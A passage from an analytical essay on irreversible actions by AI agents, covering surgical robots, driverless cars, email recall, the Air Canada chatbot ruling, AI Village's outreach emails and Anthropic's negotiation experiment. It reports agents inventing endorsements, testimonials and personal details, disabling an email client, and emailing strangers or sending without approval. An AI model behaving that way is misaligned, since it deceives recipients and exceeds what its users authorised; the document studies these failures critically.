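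The gallbladders were also easier to operate on than those a surgeon normally sees. People preparing the training tissue had already cut away what covered the two tubes, and they excluded about 10% of the organs for unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. Wrong cuts are probably most likely in such organs. The tissue also didn't bleed or move with breathing, although the robot coped when the team added red dye to imitate blood. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer. Both used instruments altered so that they didn't actually clip or cut, which let them work on the same organs.

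### Live animals

Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* describes STAR, a system that preceded SRT-H and operated on the intestines of four live pigs in 2022. STAR needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan. SRT-H learned from demonstrations and adapted to each organ, but it operated only on organs outside the body.

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, have since combined learning with surgery on live tissue. A surgeon removed the appendixes of four rabbits using ordinary hand-held instruments with motion sensors attached, producing 849 usable demonstrations. Most were again rehearsals, in which the surgeon went through the motions of the cut and pressed the foot pedal with the electric current off. The surgeon used current only in the final demonstration on each animal.

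Two robot arms then operated on four other rabbits and completed the appendectomy in three. The learned policy was in control for 15 to 34 seconds in each of those three. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the policy had moved anything, and the procedure was finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

The policy decided when to fire the current that cuts and seals tissue, but the current could fire only if the policy's signal exceeded a threshold twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's interlock allowed it. Before the trial, the team tested the policy on demonstrations it had not seen. Its false-fire rate was 1.9%, against a limit of 5% set in advance, and its missed-fire rate was 3.2%, against a limit of 30%. A stricter limit on false firing makes sense because the robot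 can try again after a missed burn.

The surgeon still pressed a key to tell the policy which phase the operation was in, and could take control at any moment. Yee and colleagues had built a program to recognise the phase from video, but during the live operations its output matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, so the robot, though able to make the cut, couldn't reliably identify when to make it.

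In hospitals, surgeons still make these decisions. Robots take part in almost a quarter of operations in the United States, and a surgeon controls every movement, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0, meaning no autonomy. Surgeons at a console also controlled every movement of the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs, although The Next Web's headline, *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*, could suggest that the robots acted alone.

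### A car in motion

A surgical robot can stop with its scissors open while somebody thinks, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second. If its software takes half a second to react and the brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. When a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, braking alone can no longer prevent the collision, so the point of commitment passes before the impact. At 30 km/h the car would stop in about 9 metres, so driving slowly keeps a choice open, much as waiting does for an investor.

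Almost all of these small irreversible actions are harmless. A wrong turn adds a few minutes to the trip, but a crash can do permanent harm. The agent has to act without human approval because no remote operator could approve each movement in time. Developers can test it in simulation, on closed tracks, and on public roads with a safety driver, but after that, the evidence of its safety has to come from counting crashes.

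Kusano and colleagues (2025) published such a count for Waymo's taxis in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. Waymo employees did the analysis, and the result depends on how well they matched the human estimates to the roads the taxis used. But differences this large would be hard to explain by the choice of benchmark alone.

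The count is much weaker evidence about deaths. American roads have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would also be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash in 56.7 million miles. Measuring a death rate takes far more miles than measuring an injury rate, and a company that changes its software every few months is always partly relying on figures for an older version.

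A driverless car can also cause more harm after a crash. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to the side of the road, which is normally the cautious thing to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software across its fleet to protect other pedestrians, but the recall could not undo her injuries.

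### Moving the item back

Warehouse picking uses some of the same technology as surgery, including cameras, arms and grippers, but most picks are reversible. If a robot puts a box of screws in the wrong customer's crate, the inventory system has a record of where the box was, the robot can carry it back, and no outsider has seen the change. All three of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions hold, so the action belongs in class R1. A barcode scan or a weight check can reveal the error within seconds, so there is little reason for a person to approve each pick.

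Some warehouse mistakes cannot be undone. A gripper can crush a carton of eggs, and a falling crate can injure a worker. A wrong item also becomes harder to recover once the parcel leaves the building, because the warehouse can then only compensate the customer by sending the right item and paying for the return. The point of commitment for a picking error is therefore usually when the truck leaves, which may be hours after the robot's mistake.

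As with the tubes of cells, the same wrong movement can do permanent or reversible damage, depending on what the robot is holding and what happens to that object before anyone notices.

### Learning to put things back

Reversibility also matters while a robot is learning. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries a task many times and adjusts its policy according to how well each attempt went. Each attempt must start from a similar state, so between attempts somebody has to pick up a block, refill a cup or stand the robot up again. This reset takes one command in a simulator, but with a real robot a person may spend the day doing resets.

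Eysenbach, Gu, Ibarz and Levine (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, proposed that the robot learn to do its own resets. They jointly trained a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return to the starting state. The reset policy also learned to estimate how well it could get back from any given situation. The system checked this estimate before each forward action and, if it was too low, ended the attempt and let the reset policy take over. In simulated tasks, this greatly reduced the number of times a person would have had to step in.

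The estimate is in effect a learned measure of what this particular robot can undo, so a state that is a dead end early in training may become safe once the reset policy has improved. Because the estimate comes from experience, the robot may have to get stuck several times before it learns to recognise the edge of a cliff. Such failures are acceptable in a simulator and may be acceptable when the robot is handling plastic blocks.

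A reset policy cannot rejoin a cut duct, so Hansen and colleagues changed the task to use clips that don't latch, which can be removed so that the tissue is ready for the next attempt. Otherwise, they would have needed a fresh gallbladder after each full run. But the change also means the robot gets almost no practice with what follows a real cut, such as a bleeding stump.

### What simulation leaves out

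*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews research up to the end of August 2026 on agents that act on software, people and physical equipment. Zhu and Cai point out that the physical world has no general equivalent to restoring a saved copy of a program. Sensors are noisy, calibration drifts, motors lag, and materials bend, spill and wear. They still consider simulators indispensable, because simulators can repeat a rare or dangerous event as often as needed, but they think it is a mistake to forget which uncertainties a simulator has removed.

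Before the live rabbit trial, Yee and colleagues tested 31 versions of their policy in a simulator, running each version 16 times. They modelled the organs on a rabbit cadaver and set tissue stiffness to typical values. An attempt failed if the robot pushed an instrument more than 10 millimetres off the point where it enters the body.

The simulator was much more useful than the simpler method of comparing a policy's predicted movements with a surgeon's recorded ones. As the team let training alter more of the policy's vision network, the predictions got closer to the surgeon's movements, but the failure rate in the simulator rose from 6% to 69%. The comparison with recordings checks each movement separately, whereas in the simulator each movement starts where the last one ended, so small errors can build up.

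However, the simulator was too pessimistic in one respect and too optimistic in another. The version that the team chose failed in 19% of simulated attempts, but on the real robot it never pushed an instrument that far off its entry point, either in a cadaver or in live rabbits. The simulator was too optimistic about perception because it gave the policy the correct phase of the operation, whereas the program that had to work out the phase from real video failed. The last stage the simulator could score was closing the jaws on the tissue, so the simulation ended just before the irreversible act.

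*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* replaces the hand-built simulator with a model that generates video of what the robot's actions would lead to. The video can show physically impossible events, and when one affects the outcome of a task, the people scoring the video count the attempt as a failure. This rule is cautious, but it means the failure rate includes the video model's errors as well as the robot's.

General-purpose language models have trouble even in simulated workspaces. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave current models control of cameras, robot arms and other devices, many of them simulated. On a LEGO-building task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 50% with one set of control software and 10% with another, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored at most 25%. These figures are rough because each system had only 10 to 30 test cases. The models often failed to notice misalignments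 of a few millimetres. A misplaced LEGO brick can be taken off and placed again, but an error of that size in surgery could miss the cystic duct, which is only a few millimetres wide.

### A common driver for hardware

Language models may soon have much easier access to physical equipment. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic announced a limited preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which it initially developed with the research institute HHMI Janelia. Zhu and Cai describe the standard as a common driver for programmable laboratory and manufacturing devices. Each device reports its state, accepts simple read and write commands, and carries plain-language tags describing its characteristics and the safety limits it enforces. Any suitable agent can then find and operate the device without custom software. The demonstrations included microscopes, robot arms, liquid-dispensing machines and laser alignment.

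Anthropic and its partner laboratories supplied those demonstrations themselves, and diagnosing some of the failures still required an expert's physical insight. Zhu and Cai treat the standard as a claim that agents can connect to equipment, not that they can use it competently. A device driver can pass on a safety limit but can't check whether somebody entered it correctly. They see the same imbalance across the work they reviewed, where agents have gained new abilities faster than researchers have produced evidence that the agents finish tasks reliably, recover from errors or stay within their authority. Their critical review covers selected examples, so it doesn't establish how common each problem is.

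For physical systems, Zhu and Cai recommend giving an agent more freedom in stages. Developers would start with recorded or simulated data, move to real hardware with harmless materials, then run limited procedures under expert supervision, and then introduce faults on purpose. They would let the agent work unattended for longer only after these stages. The rabbit study followed the early stages, moving from a simulator to a cadaver and then to live animals with a surgeon in charge. Zhu and Cai also warn that if an agent asks for approval after it has committed to an action, the request only notifies the person, who cannot control the outcome.

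They would like hardware drivers to include emergency stops that work independently of the model, a dry-run mode, and a declaration of whether each command is idempotent, meaning that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. That declaration helps when a connection drops before the agent can confirm that its command arrived. But an idempotent command can still be irreversible. Closing the scissors again in the same place changes nothing, yet the duct is still cut, so a driver would need a separate label for commands that the device can't undo.

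## Messages to outside parties: customer service and email

An agent can redraft a reply to a customer, check it against company policy and send it to a test account, but the customer has no answer until the real message arrives. Once the customer has read it, nobody can make them forget what it said. Customer service therefore requires irreversible actions (class R4), as does most other correspondence.

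The reader may also act on a message. Someone who reads that a refund is available can buy a ticket within minutes. Deleting the message later doesn't undo the purchase, and it removes the evidence of why they bought the ticket.

### Undo send and recall

Gmail and Outlook.com let users cancel an email shortly after clicking "send", but only because the message hasn't left yet. Gmail users have 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds to cancel, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. Outlook.com has a similar option that delays sending by up to 30 seconds, according to Microsoft's *Recall or replace a sent email*. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns that Gmail has no other way to recall an email once the time is up.

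Having half a minute to cancel a sent email helps a person who notices a missing attachment just after clicking. An agent won't notice a mistake in that time unless its developers have set up a second check, and they could run that check before the agent sends the email. A company that wants more time to catch mistakes can hold an agent's outgoing mail in a queue for an hour, if the recipient can wait that long.

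Recall deletes a delivered message from the recipients' mailboxes. In Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, it deletes even messages that people have already read unless an administrator changes the setting, according to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*. Microsoft's help page for ordinary users still says that recall works only on unopened mail. Exchange Online retries the recall for up to 24 hours. It can't delete copies that a recipient forwarded by hand or that a mailbox automatically forwarded to another organisation. If the recipient's mailbox is under a legal hold, the recalled message still turns up in searches for evidence.

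Until recently, message recall always failed across organisations, because the sender's company has no authority to delete messages from another company's mailboxes. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced a limited exception starting in mid-August 2026. The feature is off by default and works only if the receiving organisation has listed the sender's organisation as trusted. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) describes its main use as retrieving confidential information sent to a partner company by mistake.

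The partner's permission provides the missing authority, but it doesn't help once somebody has opened the message. According to Neowin's *Microsoft announces new updates for message recall feature in Exchange Online*, people who had read a message could be confused when it disappeared without explanation, so Microsoft added an optional notice that tells them about the recall. The notice clears up the confusion, but it may also make them think harder about what they read.

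Agents can handle deletion worse than these systems do. In one of the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent trying to keep information confidential had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for the next day, and five days later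 booked a flight home.

The airline refused the refund, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), treating it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

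Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on its website. The link didn't excuse the airline either, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy, so a company that did provide its terms might have had a stronger defence.

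Rivers awarded Moffatt $812.02 (Canadian), made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. The calculation contains two $10 errors, both in the airline's favour. The amounts Rivers lists for each flight give a difference of $670.88.

The payment compensated Moffatt but did not restore the earlier situation. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full fare. By the time of the decision, Moffatt had already made the trip, and the award left them close to where they would have been if the chatbot's answer had been true. The airline owed the money because a customer had relied on its careless statement, even though it had made no binding promise of a discount. An offer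 or an acceptance, by contrast, can bind a company under contract law.

The mistake also took a long time to surface. Moffatt relied on the answer within hours, but an Air Canada representative did not admit until 8 February 2023, 89 days later, that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline would update it. The tribunal's order came a year after that. Until someone corrects it, a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. If one customer a day had relied on it for those 89 days and lost the same amount, the total would have been about $58,000. An airline can easily absorb that, so the error was probably low-stakes for Air Canada in Christiano's sense, but losing $650 could matter much more to a customer.

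The decision has limited weight as law. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000 (Lerners LLP, *It was my chatbot not me*). In the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) considers the decision an incremental step from earlier ones about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

### The AI Village emails

In late 2025, a group of AI agents wrote to hundreds of people who, unlike Moffatt, had not asked a question. The agents were part of AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage. Sage gives several language-model agents their own computers, email accounts and a group chat, sets them a goal and watches what they do. The organisers say they strongly avoid intervening because they want to see how the agents act by themselves.

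Over two weeks, agents running on four of Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, according to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the organisers' own account. The agents were promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and, later, a daily puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody.

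The charity Heifer International answered two of the agents and turned both down. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Over the next few dozen emails, the agents turned this into false claims that Heifer found the tool valuable, and then that Heifer had adopted it. Another agent, Claude Opus 4.1, had both the rejection and the supposed validation in its notes, but still wrote that the tool was "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". For the puzzle game, the agents made up user numbers, testimonials and teachers who used it in class. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, sent seven emails that the organisers found truthful.

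Errors like these can stay hidden for a long time. A charity that receives an unwanted email will usually delete it without checking whether Heifer endorsed the tool or writing back to correct the claim. The agents therefore received almost no feedback.

In the week before Christmas, the organisers gave the agents a new goal of doing as many acts of kindness as possible and getting confirmation that people appreciated each one. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) says the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to software developers and educators. Its detailed story of the week, which was written by a Claude model and may contain mistakes, mentions one clearly positive reply. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied "Stop," and Dan Abramov, a developer, wrote that spamming people was not a kindness.

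Rob Pike, who helped create the language Go, reacted furiously in public to a thank-you email from an AI agent. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how the email was sent. The agent found Pike's address in the technical record of a code change he had made. It typed the address, the subject line and six paragraphs of thanks, and clicked "send" about six minutes after its first log entry about Pike. Until that click, anybody could have closed the window and left no trace. The agent checked only that the email had gone out, by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and confirming that the number of messages in its sent folder had risen from 58 to 59.

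Willison objects that the organisers focus on the agents' mistakes in their account of the earlier emails, when the real problem was letting agents write to strangers without human review. Pike's case supports him, since Pike's complaint was not about factual errors and a more accurate agent would have sent him much the same email.

On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and then to stop posting comments and proposed changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Adam Binksmith, one of AI Village's creators, told Willison that the organisers should probably have done this when the agents began writing to charities. He thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time. That is probably true of each email, but several recipients minded more than he had expected.

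The new rule is only an instruction. Willison first thought that the organisers should have disabled the email accounts, then realised that an agent with free use of a browser could register a new account elsewhere. A company has much firmer control if it gives its agent a tool for drafting emails but no browser or other means of sending them.

Agents have continued to email strangers. Drawing on a New York Times report, Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* describes a message to the researcher Cameron Berg from "Isabella Cognita", an agent running on Claude Opus 5. In 2026 Willison also criticised an experiment in which an AI system manages a café. When the system gets an order wrong, it often sends the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. This compensates for the mistake if the supplier hasn't packed the goods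 yet, but somebody has to read all of those emails.

### Students and an agent that sends without asking

People who use agents seem to care a great deal about this last step. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent like this one. Each student did the same five tasks in the same order and rated the agent after each one on scales from 1 to 5. The documents were invented, and the email went to a test account.

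| Task | Stakes, as the researchers set them | Success | Trust | Wants the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

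The students wanted to be asked first significantly more in the email task than in any other task, and they trusted the agent significantly less than in every task except planning the schedule. The submission check, which had the highest stakes, scored about the same as the low-stakes tasks. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a person to review it.

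Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that people accept the quality of the work but wish the agent had not gone ahead without permission. Eight of the 20 had a milder version of the complaint in the scheduling task, where the agent saved a file they hadn't asked for.

People seem to withdraw trust more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. But the design can't separate irreversibility from visibility because the email was both, as Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge. They claim only that high stakes alone are not enough to produce the effect. The comparison with the submission check is also awkward, because they classed that task as irreversible too, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student would still have had to submit it.

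Two other explanations are hard to rule out. The email task had the lowest score for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a less satisfactory email. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so the email was each student's first experience of the agent acting on the outside world. Neither explains well why students wanted to be asked so much more in this task than in the others. Because the sample was only 20 students from one department, the exact scores matter less than the complaint that all 20 raised.

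### Messages that go out without a person

Under both the students' preference and the rule for class R4, a person approves every message to an outsider. Large companies would find this very hard to do. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised field experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Reviewing those chats for only 20 seconds each would take almost 3,800 hours.

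In an experiment at Alibaba, an agent could resolve some standardised chats by itself, while people handled the rest entirely. Across all chats, the agent made service significantly faster without materially changing its quality. That average includes chats the agent never touched, so it could partly hide a drop in quality in the agent's own chats. The experiment is two years old, and agents can probably resolve a wider range of chats now.

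Workers could take over when the agent ran into difficulty. This kept quality up when the problem was technical and beyond the agent's abilities. It helped less when the customer was already frustrated, partly because workers put different amounts of effort into the two kinds of case. By the time a worker takes over, the customer has also read the agent's replies, and the worker may find it easier to correct factual errors than to calm the customer.

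*Selling in the Wild* (October 2026) tested a sales agent called Javo on 85 commercial websites. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent. Compared with human sales staff, the test ruled out a shortfall of more than 7%, but not a smaller one, and Javo cost 1.8% as much per conversation. Returns, cancellations, claims and complaints all stayed within limits set in advance. These measures matter more here than revenue because an agent that wins sales by misinforming customers should produce more returns and complaints later, though they would miss customers who never found out they were misled.

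Much depends on whether an agent can tell when to hand a customer over to a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) evaluates an agent that questions customers and then routes them to the right staff. The agent handed over more than 90% of the cases that needed a person, and more than 90% of the cases it handed over did need one. It may still have kept nearly one in ten of the customers who needed a person, and the delay could be expensive if a customer is reporting fraud.

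*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) deals with the similar problem of letting a support agent act alone only part of the time. In a test on single actions, the basic version of its model predicted the right action 76% of the time, and two further training methods lowered that to 69% and 70%. An agent that picks the wrong action a quarter of the time could still be useful if it recognises most of those cases and leaves them to a person.

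All of these messages are irreversible once somebody has read them, so irreversibility alone can't determine which ones an agent should send without human review. An agent can reasonably do so if the recipient asked for the message, the content repeats something already checked, and the company could remedy the worst likely misunderstanding. Most replies about opening hours or the location of a parcel meet these conditions. An unsolicited thank-you note to a stranger does not, even if it looks harmless, and neither does a confidential file going to a new address. Accepting an offer or posting publicly commits the sender to more than an ordinary reply, so a person has more reason to review it first.

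Air Canada's chatbot answered a question about bereavement fares with a refund rule that was wrong and that nobody had checked. The airline could easily afford the resulting loss. Someone could have approved one correct paragraph about these fares for the chatbot to give to everyone who asked, without having to read every chat.

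## Negotiation: agents that make binding deals

A company can approve an answer about fares in advance, but it can't do the same for a negotiation, because each offer depends on the last reply. A negotiating agent therefore needs some freedom over price and terms. Its work also has no value until both sides commit. If either side could drop the deal later, the seller couldn't safely turn away other buyers and the buyer couldn't plan around the delivery. Making a deal thus requires an irreversible action, because neither side can undo the commitment alone.

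Keeping a choice open usually has a value (option value), but in bargaining a party can sometimes gain by giving a choice up.

### The power to bind oneself

Suppose a seller will accept any price above 60 and a buyer will pay any price below 100. Any price in between leaves both better off and determines how they divide the gain of 40. At 80, each gains 20. If the buyer announces that he will pay no more than 65, the seller has little reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain by paying 90 and can change his mind. But if the buyer really can't pay more than 65, and the seller knows it, the seller has to choose between gaining 5 and gaining nothing. A seller who cares only about money takes the 5, and the buyer gains 35.

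In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling described such tactics as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". The essay became the second chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He later wrote in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of a book on game theory, and then saw it used in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

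In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so the seller can believe him when he refuses to pay more. In the example with 60 and 100, the forfeit would have to be at least 35. With a forfeit of only 20, the buyer would still gain 1 from a price of 79, so the seller could hold out for that price.

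The seller can get around the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. A commitment is therefore stronger if the people who could cancel it are hard to reach. Schelling points out that a buyer can use a bargaining agent to make this kind of commitment. If a board of directors has authorised its agent to pay $16,000 and can't meet again for months, the agent has no power to offer more. This works only if the agent's instructions are hard to change and the other side can see that they are.

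An AI agent doesn't automatically meet either condition. Its user can give it a firm limit and go offline, but the other side usually can't read its instructions, and the user could rewrite them in a minute. When a buyer's agent writes that it has no authority to go above 65, the seller has no more reason to believe it than to believe a person who wrote the same thing. A marketplace could change that by recording each agent's limit before bargaining starts and rejecting any deal outside it.

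### When both sides commit

The seller can use the same tactic. If he binds himself to accept no less than 95, he keeps 35 and the buyer gets 5. But if both bind themselves this way before hearing from each other, no price satisfies both commitments, and they lose the whole 40. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter. Each commitment takes effect when the sender signs it, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives.

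Suppose a buyer and seller who don't commit would settle at 80, and the buyer thinks the seller has committed with probability *q*. Committing is then worth 35(1 − *q*) to the buyer, and not committing is worth 20(1 − *q*) + 5*q*, so committing is better as long as *q* is below three quarters. In one equilibrium, each side commits three quarters of the time. They then fail to make a deal in 9 cases out of 16, and each gains 8.75 on average instead of 20. Either side would gain from being the only one able to commit, but here both would be better off if neither could.

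Most real commitments are weaker than this, because someone can break them by accepting a penalty. Dutta (2024) models bargainers who can concede after committing, but only with a penalty. They either agree at once or make incompatible demands, in which case there is a delay before one of them accepts the penalty and concedes.

Agents can face this danger even though they exchange offers in seconds, because users often set their limits before the agents meet, without knowing the other user's limit. This is much like Schelling's letter writers posting two signed letters at once. An agent that can ask its user for a new limit may still save the deal, but the other side then has less reason to treat that agent's limit as final.

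### What each step gives away

A negotiation passes several points of commitment before anyone pays.

| Step | What nobody can take back | What remedy remains |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing a limit or a budget | The other side's knowledge of it | None that removes the knowledge |
| Making an offer | Anything the other side has already done because of it | The offeror can usually withdraw it before the other side accepts |
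| Accepting an offer | The other side's right to insist on the deal | Both sides agree to cancel, or the contract or the law allows withdrawal |
| Paying or delivering | Any use the other side has made of the money or goods | A refund or a return, if the other side is willing and able |

Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, revealing a limit is strictly irreversible (R4). A contract with a fixed cancellation fee is compensable (R2), while one that ends only if the other side agrees is hard to recover (R3). The earliest step in a negotiation can therefore be the hardest to undo, even though it looks like just conversation.

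Schelling also suggests dividing a bargain into parts to reduce the risk at each step. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives too, whoever pays second may be tempted to cheat. If they alternate small contributions, neither risks more than a single contribution. A company can do much the same by ordering a tenth of the goods first and seeing whether they arrive.

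### When software makes the contract

Schelling remarks that corporations have the right to sue and also the "right" to be sued. The second helps a company borrow money, because nobody would lend to it if no court could hold it to its promise. An AI agent can't be sued, so its promise is worth something only if the law holds its user to it.

In the United States, section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for states to enact, allows electronic agents to form contracts. Under West Virginia's version, *Automated transaction*, the agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An agent and a person can also form one, for example if the person chooses to do something that they know will cause the agent to complete the deal. The Massachusetts version has the same rules. Colorado's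 version also includes a rule that the ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms, so section 14 doesn't settle what an unclear promise means.

A user therefore can't escape a deal just by saying he never saw it, just as Air Canada couldn't disown its chatbot's statement. The exceptions are narrow. Section 10 of the Act protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10. The individual can avoid the result if the system gave no chance to correct the mistake and they report it promptly, return what they received and haven't benefited from it.

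This rule doesn't help a company whose own agent makes a foolish offer. The company has to rely on the general law of mistake, under which a one-sided error is usually an excuse only if the other party knew or should have known about it, or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. This makes moderate errors harder to escape than absurd ones, because a car offered for $1 is obviously a mistake, while one offered at 10% below its value looks like a bargain.

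Cooling-off periods are also limited. Consumers in the European Union can generally withdraw from an online purchase from a business within 14 days. The American federal rule gives buyers three business days to cancel some sales made at their home or at temporary premises, but it doesn't cover purchases made entirely online. Neither rule covers contracts between businesses or sales between private individuals.

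### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained over real goods on behalf of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for purchases and sales. The agents then posted advertisements, made offers and closed deals in Slack, an office messaging program. They didn't consult the employees during the bargaining or ask them to approve deals.

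Anthropic ran four copies of this market and revealed only at the end which one counted. Every agent in that copy ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000, or about $22 per deal. Participants then met and exchanged the goods. They were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way in the real world.

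One agent agreed to a deal for a snowboard identical to one its user already owned. It had correctly worked out what he liked, but it hadn't learned from a short interview that he had one. He would have caught the mistake at once if the agent had asked him before accepting. In another exchange, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and one of the agents made up a detail about having just moved into a new flat. The employees and the dog met as agreed, and the invention did no harm, but a false statement about a car's brakes could have caused harm.

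These deals were only weakly binding. Anthropic promised participants that they could carry out the exchanges, but its report describes no penalty for refusing to hand over an item. Colleagues could also easily swap things back, and the buyer of the duplicate snowboard could put it up for sale again. Each participant had a budget of $100 and most items cost far less, so the work was low-stakes in Christiano's sense, at least for errors that somebody noticed.

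One agent's advertisement for a bicycle also stated that its user had up to $100 to spend. This revealed little because everyone in the experiment had the same budget. In an ordinary market, the seller would have learned the buyer's limit before bargaining began.

### The cost of a weaker agent

In two of the other three markets, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across 44 items that sold in both of these markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more per item. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller.

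A second estimate used all four markets and accounted for the models on both sides. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median item cost $12. The estimate may be somewhat too high because it covers only completed deals and Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split of that size could easily arise by chance.

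The deals in the mixed markets weren't binding, but the agents negotiated under the same kind of instructions in all four markets, so the price gap would probably appear in a binding market too. It would also be difficult to correct. The owner of two snowboards can see that something went wrong, but a buyer who overpays by $2.45 sees only a reasonable price. If a company's agent made 100,000 similar purchases a year and overpaid by that much each time, the company would lose $245,000, even though no individual deal looked worth disputing. To find the problem, somebody would have to compare the agent's prices with those of a stronger agent.

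### A tournament with nothing at stake

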